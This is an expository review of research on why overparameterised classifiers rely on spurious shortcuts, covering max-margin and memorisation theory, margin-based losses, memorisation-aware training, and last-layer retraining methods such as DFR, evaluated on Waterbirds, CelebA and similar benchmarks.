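### The cost of memorising an example

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied the effect of a preference for small norms when the data contain a shortcut. In their analysis, each input has three parts: a core feature, equal to the label plus noise; a spurious feature, equal to the attribute plus very little noise; and a long vector of pure noise. When this vector is long enough, the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal. The model can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of that example's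 noise vector to its weights, which changes the example's score but barely changes any other.

Memorising an example increases the norm. If the noise vector has squared length $\sigma^2$, raising the example's margin by $r$ adds $r^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared norm of the weights, and these costs add up over examples. Sagawa and colleagues compare the cost of two kinds of classifier that fit all $n$ training examples, of which $n_{\min}$ belong to the minority groups:

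$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2},$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. The first bound is for the cheapest classifier that ignores the core feature. It only has to memorise the minority, because the shortcut already gives the majority a sufficient margin. The second is for any classifier that ignores the shortcut. A noisy core feature misleads in every group, so such a classifier has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset.

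Suppose that 50 of 1,000 examples are in the minority, and that the core feature is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The core feature then has the wrong sign with a probability of 15.9%, or in about 159 examples. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorise 50 examples, compared with at least 159 for a model that follows the core feature.

This count is an illustration, not the theorem. It ignores two things: every margin must be at least 1, and the max-margin solution can mix the two features. We can include both if we assume that the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal with length 1 and that the attribute has no noise. A shortcut weight of 1 then gives the majority a margin of 1 and the minority a margin of $-1$. Raising 50 margins by 2 adds $50 \times 4 = 200$ to the squared norm, for a total of 201. Using the core feature alone gives a squared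 norm of about 460. The mixture with the smallest squared norm, about 140, puts a weight of roughly 0.8 on the shortcut and 0.5 on the core feature. On new examples, where the memorised details are useless, this mixture would be right for over 99% of the majority but only about a quarter of the minority.

The theorem also covers such mixtures. With enough noise features, the max-margin solution has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. But the theorem requires extreme conditions. The minority must have at least 100 training examples and make up at most one in 2,001 of the total, so the training set must contain more than 200,000 examples. In Waterbirds, the minority makes up one in 20. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism can cause the failure, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so at ordinary proportions.

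### Larger models with worse minority accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of their models and trained them on a loss that gave every group the same total weight. For CelebA they used a ten-layer ResNet and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they took image features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from them, and trained only a linear classifier on the random features.

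| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks that fit all training examples | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. In the large models, the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, had the highest test error even though their training error was zero.

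The equal weighting was essential to the good results of the small models. With ordinary ERM, worst-group test error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds whatever the size of the model. A small ERM model has no need to memorise the minority, because it can misclassify those examples at little cost to the average loss. Memorisation therefore cannot be the only reason that ERM fails. It explains why the failure survives when the loss does penalise errors on the minority. (A fixed set of weights on the examples does not alter the max-margin solution, so in a large enough model their effect can wear off.)

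The effect of a model's size also depends on how it is trained. A strong penalty on large weights kept large models from fitting all their training data and greatly reduced their worst-group error. With this penalty, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as models grew, over the range of sizes that Sagawa and colleagues tried, but on CelebA the best model was still a small one.

Simulations tested the two quantities in the counting argument, the majority fraction and the noise in the core features relative to the spurious ones. Each of 3,000 examples had 100 core coordinates and 100 spurious ones, with 100 times as much noise variance in the core coordinates, and 90% of the examples were in the majority. A small model had the best worst-group test error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did better than all the small ones when the majority fraction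 was 50%, and also when the spurious coordinates were noisier than the core ones. Both changes reduce the advantage of using the shortcut and memorising its exceptions.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) estimated separately how hard the core and spurious parts of each Waterbirds image are to learn, then used these estimates to select a tenth of the training set without group labels. Training with ordinary ERM on the selected images instead of the full set raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points. This also fits the explanation above, but making the shortcut less useful may not account for the whole gain, because the selection favours informative images as well as a better mix of groups.

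### Geometric skew

Sagawa and colleagues assume that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, but note that this need not hold in real data. A bird's shape is enough to tell whether it is a waterbird. A model that recognised and used the shape perfectly would have nothing to memorise, so the counting argument would not apply.

Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a model would use a spurious attribute even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In their two-feature example, the max-margin solution puts no weight on the spurious attribute, however strong the correlation. But when they trained max-margin classifiers on random features of MNIST digits, the classifiers' norm grew with the number of training examples. They do not explain this growth, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder digits.

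Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest-norm weights on the core features alone that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest-norm weights that do this for the minority examples only. The minority is small, so $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. Because of it, the classifier can reduce its norm by using the shortcut to separate most of the majority and the core features mainly for the few remaining examples. Geometric skew is separate from the statistical skew of the previous section and does not disappear with longer training.

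Write $r$ for the ratio $\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and let the spurious attribute be $+1$ or $-1$. In their class of easy tasks, the weight on the attribute satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the attribute then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, and the same change lowers the margin by at most 0.22. The lower bound is uninformative once $r$ exceeds 0.25. A stronger correlation makes the minority smaller, which lowers $r$, so reliance on the shortcut should grow. It did grow in the digit task, where the max-margin classifier's accuracy on images with the attribute reversed fell as the training correlation got stronger.

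Nagarajan and colleagues apply the same reasoning, less formally, to neural networks. In one test, they gave most pictures in a cats-and-dogs dataset a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one, with no visible correlation between colour and label. When they tested a ResNet on greenish pictures only, its accuracy dropped by at least 20 points. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

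A model can put positive weight on the shortcut without making errors. Puli and colleagues give an example of one with 100% test accuracy. They also object that the geometric argument does not distinguish between using the core feature and using noise. Weights that fit a few dozen digits may reflect the digits' shapes or accidents of those particular images, and only the latter would be memorisation.

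### Shortcuts without overparameterisation

Puli and colleagues use inputs made up of a shortcut, a core feature equal to the label, and $d-2$ separate coordinates of random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, and its signal is $B$ times as strong as the core feature's.

One experiment used $B = 10$ and $d = 300$, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, and tested it on data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 epochs, the model classified all its training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut worked and about 30% of those where the shortcut misled.

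This model has only 300 weights, far too few to fit 1,000 arbitrary labels. But it only has to memorise about 100 examples, because the shortcut correctly predicts the labels of the other 900 or so.

Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions can require a smaller weight norm than using a perfect core feature. Giving every example a margin of 1 with the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1. The shortcut has a stronger signal and needs a weight of only $1/B$. A noise vector has a squared length of about $d$, so raising the margins of $k$ exceptions by 2 adds about $4k/d$ to the squared norm. With 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples, $d = 900$ and $B = 10$, the total is about $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. The actual total is higher because the noise vectors are not exactly orthogonal, so memorising one example disturbs the margins of others. A rough allowance for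 these disturbances brings it to about 0.3, still well below 1.

The theorem makes this precise. For a large enough training set, suppose that

- fewer than a tenth of the $n$ examples are exceptions,
- $d$ is at least a constant times $k \ln(3n)$, and
- $B$ is greater than another constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$.

Then, with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$, the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin solution's score than the core feature does. Such a model classifies at most half of new minority examples correctly. All three conditions can hold when $d$ is smaller than $n$, provided the exceptions are few enough. The last condition limits the result to shortcuts whose signal is much stronger than the core feature's, and the proof does not give practical values for the constants.

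### Losses that equalise margins

A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas a shortcut makes the margins unequal. Puli and colleagues prove that in their task, when there are fewer weights than examples, a linear classifier with exactly equal positive margins must use the core feature and nothing else. They therefore propose to replace the log-loss with a loss that starts to rise again once a margin is large enough. They tried four of these:

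- **σ-damp** multiplies the margin by $1 - \sigma(m/T)$ before computing the log-loss, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ a constant. The loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28T$. (The paper gives $0.278T$, which is the value that enters the log-loss at that point.)
- **σ-stitch** uses the ordinary log-loss up to a chosen margin and its mirror image beyond it.
- **marg-log** adds the penalty $\lambda \ln(1+m^2)$ to the log-loss.
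- **Spectral decoupling**, the remedy from the work on gradient starvation, adds a multiple of $m^2$.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the range over the four losses. For the first three rows, Puli and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For the other rows, they had no group labels and used average accuracy with both classes weighted equally.

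| Dataset | Group labels in validation data | ERM | Four margin losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | yes | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | yes | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | no | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | no | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ERM in every comparison, with the largest gains on CelebA without group labels. But each figure is the average of only two runs, and the ERM runs on CelebA varied a lot. The losses also had separate settings for each class, so the gains on CelebA, like the earlier result for spectral decoupling, may simply come from settings that favour the answer "blond".

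The theory does not fully explain the gains either. These networks are overparameterised, so they can reach equal margins in many ways, including some that use the shortcut. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that weight decay helps to select a good solution.

Puli and colleagues found another sign that margins matter in plain ERM's results on CelebA. Changing the learning rate and weight decay moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The best model came from epoch 13 of a run with a high learning rate, when the loss was still about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples. The researchers think the unstable training kept the margins from growing, as their own losses are designed to do.

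### What the proofs assume

The three results describe the same kind of solution but differ on why it has a small norm.

| | Core feature | Why the shortcut saves norm | Weights compared with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | noisier than the shortcut | fewer examples to memorise | many more |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | perfect | a few examples are much cheaper to fit than all of them | no restriction |
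| Puli and colleagues | perfect | a strong shortcut signal and cheap memorisation | can be fewer |

All three proofs cover linear models at the end of training, with the features already given. A ResNet learns its features, so none of the proofs directly covers the networks trained on Waterbirds. It is also debatable which assumption best suits that dataset. The bird determines the label, as two of the proofs require, but a network's imperfect estimate of the bird's shape acts like a noisy core feature.

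The Sagawa and Puli accounts make a prediction that researchers can test without settling this question. If models can keep the shortcut only because they memorise the exceptions, a model that cannot memorise should have to learn the core feature.

### Training with and without the means to memorise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained a model on two versions of an artificial dataset. In both, the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and had a signal five times as strong as the core feature's. In the first version, the inputs contained only these two features. The model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the remaining examples, and did well on new minority examples. In the second version, each input also had its own random features. The model used these to fit the minority examples, and its training loss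 went to zero, but it failed on new minority examples.

The shortcut was equally strong and common in both versions, so the opportunity to memorise explains the different results. Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of the result for linear models as the dataset grows very large and weight decay approaches zero. The proof assumes many example-specific features and a sufficiently strong shortcut.

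Every photograph has details of its own that cannot simply be removed, so Bayat and colleagues change the loss instead, in a method they call memorisation-aware training (MAT). For each training example, MAT uses predictions from a model that did not train on that example and so could not have memorised it. These predictions come from cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which trains two networks on different halves of the data. MAT converts these predictions to calibrated probabilities and adds their logarithms to the outputs of the network it is training.

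Suppose the held-out prediction assigns the waterbird class a probability of 10% for a waterbird on land and 90% for a waterbird on water. If the new network still gives both classes equal scores on each image, its loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$ on the first and $-\ln 0.9 = 0.1$ on the second, and the first image has nine times as much influence on the next step. The added term already accounts for what the shortcut explains, so the network reduces its loss most by learning what the shortcut gets wrong.

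The table shows worst-group test accuracy when no group labels were available for training or model selection. The last column is for group DRO with groups that XRM inferred.

| Dataset | ERM | MAT | XRM and group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.2% |

MAT did much better than ERM on the two image datasets. But group DRO did about as well as MAT there with the same held-out information, and better on CivilComments. Much of MAT's gain may therefore come from information about which examples the shortcut misclassifies, rather than from anything specific to memorisation.

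Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the outputs is more robust than reweighting because it changes the solution that training converges to, and they show this in a small logistic regression experiment. The shift in that experiment grows with the norm of the weights, but the shift in MAT is fixed before training starts. With a fixed shift $s$, the loss at a large margin $m$ is about $e^{-(m+s)} = e^{-s}e^{-m}$, which is the same as giving the example a weight of $e^{-s}$. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, a linear model would then still approach the ordinary max-margin solution. MAT stops training early, based on worst-group accuracy with known or inferred groups, and this may be an important part of its success.

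They also measured memorisation more directly, by estimating how much including an example in the training set changes the probability the model gives to that example's correct label. For ERM on Waterbirds, this effect was larger in the minority groups. MAT reduced it overall and made it more similar across groups, and group DRO reduced it somewhat for the minority. Less memorisation went together with better minority accuracy, but we can't tell from these measurements which caused the other, because a network that has learned the birds' shapes would also depend less on individual images.

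Memorisation can be harmless. Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to data with errors in the target values, and gave each example features unique to it. When these features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them only to fit the remaining errors, so it still predicted new inputs well. When the features were ten times as strong, the model relied on them instead of learning all of the curve. By this account, memorising mislabeled birds could be harmless, but a model that memorises correctly labeled waterbirds on land can fit the training data without learning what a waterbird looks like.

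### Memorisation inside trained networks

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, looked for memorisation inside a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. For a given training image, they searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would flip the model's prediction while leaving its predictions for other images alone. Flipping the prediction took fewer removals for images of blond men than for images from other groups. Removing the neurons found for a single image of a blond man improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

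Nanfack and Belilovsky then built a network in which they could switch memorisation off. In one layer, a fifth of the neurons were used for every training example, and each example also used a random selection of the rest. These extra neurons could store details of individual images, and the researchers removed them at test time. Worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% with the extra neurons in place, as in ERM, and was about 80% without them. This is the most direct evidence for the memorisation account in a deep network, since both figures come from the same trained weights. It also suggests that the shared neurons had learned a good deal about hair colour.

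*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three channels (units of a convolutional layer) in the whole network changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups but by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups. The paper concludes that a few critical channels memorise the minority examples.

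This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network had not fitted the minority groups. Before anything was removed, its training accuracy was 47.83% for landbirds on water and 69.64% for waterbirds on land. Small changes to a network easily flip predictions that are barely right or barely wrong, so they would affect these groups most even if the network had memorised none of their images.

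## What the network still knows: core features and last-layer retraining

A classifier that mislabels waterbirds on land may never have learned to recognise the birds, or it may recognise them but give the background more weight when it picks a label. The CelebA experiment with removable neurons suggested the second explanation.

The two faults sit in different parts of the network. The early layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $e(x)$. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. The last layer is linear, and with two classes it computes a single score:

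$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b.$$

Suppose one feature is $+1$ for the shape of a waterbird and $-1$ for the shape of a landbird, and another is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. With weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Setting the second weight to zero corrects the mistake. If no feature carried any information about the bird, changing these weights could not help.

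The first fault can occur in theory. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyzes a two-layer convolutional network and proves that it learns the spurious feature quickly, while its response to the core feature barely changes from its initial value.

### Birds on a grey background

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked for the core feature in networks trained on Waterbirds. They made several versions of the training set and tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

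| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training data contained no birds on the wrong background, and the network performed badly on such images. But when the background was removed, it classified the birds almost as well as a network trained on images of birds alone. Much as in the example above, its score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

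Kirichenko and colleagues then reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious attribute. When the two were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, about as low as in the original task. A pretrained ResNet therefore seems to learn birds about as readily as backgrounds, which makes it doubtful that networks fail on Waterbirds because the background is a much simpler feature.

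The grey images are inconclusive, because an empty background can still affect the network's prediction. A more direct test is to train a new last layer on the existing features and measure how well it classifies the bird.

### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this idea, works as follows.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set, without group labels.
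2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. Pass a held-out set of examples through the frozen layers and save the features.
3. Build a balanced set from the held-out examples by keeping everything in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of the balanced set, with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
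5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the weights. The result is the new last layer.

In the balanced set, the background is uncorrelated with the label, so the first gradient step in the earlier linear example would leave the spurious weight at zero.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. On Waterbirds, where the balanced set has about 500 images for 2,048 features, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

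The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. For CivilComments, the worst group is the worst of the 16 overlapping ones.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

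DFR matched group DRO to within two points on three of the datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. Refitting takes minutes at most, while group DRO trains the whole network, usually several times to find good settings. DFR worked even when the original network did very poorly. With one choice of learning rate and weight decay, ERM reached only 24.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and refitting the last layer of the same network raised this to 88.0%.

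The two methods use different information, though. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs labels only for the held-out set. But DFR trains on that set, whereas group DRO uses it only for tuning. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR roughly 125 new images of waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. The balanced set is also quite effective without the ordinary training set. Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet network on it alone gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

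### New examples and memorised ones

To compare DFR fairly with group DRO, Kirichenko and colleagues also took the balanced set from the training data. In one version, the network had already trained on those examples. In another, they left minority examples out of the ERM stage and used them only to fit the last layer.

| Worst-group accuracy | Held-out set | Training set | Training set, minority left out of ERM |
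|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

On CelebA, leaving blond men out of the data used to learn the network's features improved worst-group accuracy by more than eight points. Memorisation could explain this. Once the network has memorised a photograph of a blond man, its features for that photograph may differ from its features for a new one, so a last layer fitted to memorised photographs will do worse on new ones. A plot of the Waterbirds features showed such a shift. Minority images from the training set lay in a different region from minority test images, while held-out minority images lay in the same region as the test images. However, leaving the minority out of feature learning on Waterbirds made almost no difference to accuracy.

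### Measuring the quality of features

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to measure the quality of a network's features, which they defined as the worst-group accuracy the network reaches after its last layer is refit on a balanced held-out set. This separates the quality of the features from how the original last layer weighted them. They applied the measure to the four standard datasets, a set of satellite images and a set of chest X-rays.

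On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. With a refitted last layer, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across all the datasets, no robust training method tested beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer. Refitting improved the best group DRO runs only on the satellite images, where the held-out set was also more recent than the training set. This suggests that group DRO mostly learns better weights for features that ERM also learns.

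Early stopping and weight decay had a similar effect. Late in training, the worst-group accuracy of several methods fell, but refitting the last layer recovered it, so the networks still contained the information about the core feature. On CelebA, the network without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest afterwards.

The network's features also encode the spurious attribute. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to predict the background of Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%. DFR leaves this information in the features and only stops the last layer from using it.

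These findings narrow down the earlier explanations but do not establish which is right. The max-margin proofs concern a linear classifier on given features, which is a fair description of a last layer, and they do not require the core feature to be missing. Gradient starvation is defined by the trained network's response to a feature, so a starved feature could still be present one layer down. The results do count against a strong form of simplicity bias, in which a network whose output does not depend on a complex feature has also failed to represent it. Shah and colleagues observed only what their networks' outputs depended on. Because DFR starts from a trained network, it cannot show how training arrived at the wrong weights.

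### How much comes from pretraining

On Waterbirds, much of a network's core-feature representation comes from ImageNet pretraining rather than from ERM on the dataset itself. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layers of networks trained on Waterbirds with and without pretraining, and of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds.

| Worst-group accuracy after DFR | Waterbirds | CelebA |
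|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained on the dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

Waterbirds has too few images for a network to learn good bird features from scratch, and a network pretrained on ImageNet hardly needs those images. The pattern reverses on CelebA, which has 34 times as many images. The CelebA result is therefore much better evidence that ERM itself learns a core feature alongside a shortcut.

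Izmailov and colleagues found the same in a larger comparison. ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network, reached 94.0% on Waterbirds after pretraining on a bigger version of ImageNet and 94.3% after further training on Waterbirds. That version of ImageNet includes many of the same bird species as classes. The researchers advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning.

The choice of network and pretraining changed the quality of the features far more than robust training did. Across 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, those with higher average accuracy under ERM also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The relationship was roughly linear, and convolutional networks and transformers followed the same trend. The highest worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both from ordinary ERM followed by DFR. Augmenting the training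 images had mixed effects. Erasing random patches made the features worse on Waterbirds, possibly because a patch can hide a whole bird but rarely a whole background.

### Refitting with few or no group labels

DFR needs group labels for its held-out set, which are often unavailable. Several studies found that refitting can help without them. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports large gains with no group labels except for model selection, and with only a handful of class labels. *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, an earlier version of that work by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, notes that in some cases a significant part of the gain comes from balancing the classes alone.

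Balancing classes also changes the balance of groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA and about 5.7% of its blond people. If half of the refitting set is blond, blond men make up about 2.9% of it, more than three times their original share. Class balancing cannot help on MultiNLI, because its three classes are already equally common.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, proposed, goes further by using the ERM network's own mistakes. It refits the last layer on held-out data and gives example $i$ the weight

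$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gave the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples with that label, and $\gamma \ge 0$ is a setting to tune. At $\gamma = 0$ the method only balances the classes. At $\gamma = 4$, a waterbird on land with a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as a waterbird on water with a probability of 0.9. Minority examples tend to get low probabilities, so the weights favour them without anyone having to identify them.

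It was harder to explain why refitting the last layer seemed to help even when the held-out set was a random part of the training data, where minority examples were just as scarce. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards their average. Majority examples dominate that average, so the original last layer would be biased. Held-out features would not have collapsed, so a new layer fitted to them could approach a fairer max-margin solution.

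Their experiments did not support this. Collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs on any of the four standard datasets. The refitted layer approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and its smallest margin poorly predicted its accuracy on the groups.

Group balance explained the gains much better. When the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, refitting did not improve on ERM. Worst-group accuracy rose substantially when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and fell when it was less balanced. Hill and colleagues conclude that both class balancing and AFR work mainly by making the groups effectively more equal. By this account, refitting itself helps little, and the new last layer's performance depends on how balanced its data is. DFR, which uses a fully balanced set, still performs best.

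### When the core feature is weak

DFR does worse as the shortcut approaches perfection. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits in five classes, each with its own colour. Without any correlation between class and colour, ERM scored 94.5% on the worst group. When the colour matched in 95% of the training images, DFR reached 91.6%. At 99.5% it reached 80.4%, and at 100% it reached 77.3%. (ERM itself scored zero in the last two cases, so even there the features held a good deal of information about the digits.)

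They also revisited the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple digit sits above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could classify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the new layer could still classify lower pictures of digits or clothes well, but not those of cars and trucks.

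A control experiment makes the perfect-match results less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digits alone, then refitted the last layer on the full images. These networks had never seen the lower pictures, but the refitted layer classified them with 92.5% accuracy for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for cars and trucks. For clothes and vehicles, this was about as accurate as refitting networks that had trained on the full images. A new last layer can therefore recover a feature that the network never learned for the task, because features learned from one kind of picture are useful for another. Training with a perfect shortcut clearly improved accuracy only for the lower digits, where it reached 99%, compared with about 92% in the control.

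The information may sometimes be present in earlier layers of the network but lost before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fits a classifier to features selected from all layers and reports significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Last-layer retraining also only partly corrects ImageNet networks' preference for texture over shape. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with the original textures removed, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

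### When the balanced set is tiny

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested DFR under much harsher conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights, in most cases on only 800 images. In the "symmetric" datasets, the spurious attribute matched the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the "asymmetric" datasets, this held for one class, and the other was evenly split. Each minority group had eight training images.

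Delzer and Bender used five tasks. In Squares, the model classifies a small square as dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Smiling and Blond use CelebA photographs, and the shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark in Smiling and the person's sex in Blond. In Camelyon17, the model classifies whether tissue contains breast cancer, and images from the two hospitals differ in colour. In Follicles, the only dataset they did not modify, the model predicts the stage of an ovarian follicle, which correlates with the follicle's size.

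They compared five ways to correct the same trained networks. Besides DFR and group DRO, these were:

- **P-ClArC**, which finds the direction in a layer's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC**, which finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)**, which uses a generative model to alter each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher says the true label has not changed, the altered image joins the training set under its original label.

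The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 81.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
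| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% | 14.3% | 65.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% | 38.8% | 55.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% | 65.3% | 54.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

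DFR gained less than 4 points on three of the nine datasets, and its score fell on another. Its average gain, taken over the four groups and then over the datasets, was about 4 points, compared with 7 for group DRO and 19 for CFKD. The individual figures are rough, partly because the validation sets had only two images per minority group and the Follicles test set had only about 150 images.

The test conditions put DFR at a particular disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took DFR's balanced set from the training images, so on most datasets it had only 32 images, all of which the network had already trained on. In most cases the network classified all 32 correctly before the correction began. Delzer and Bender also continued to train the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one, and because the loss was already near zero, the weights hardly changed. The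 exception was Follicles, which had 93 images per group, 81.6% of which the network classified correctly at the start. On that dataset, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by over 22 points. When it used group labels that a clustering method had inferred from heatmaps, its gain in average group accuracy on Follicles fell from 10.2 points to 3.6.

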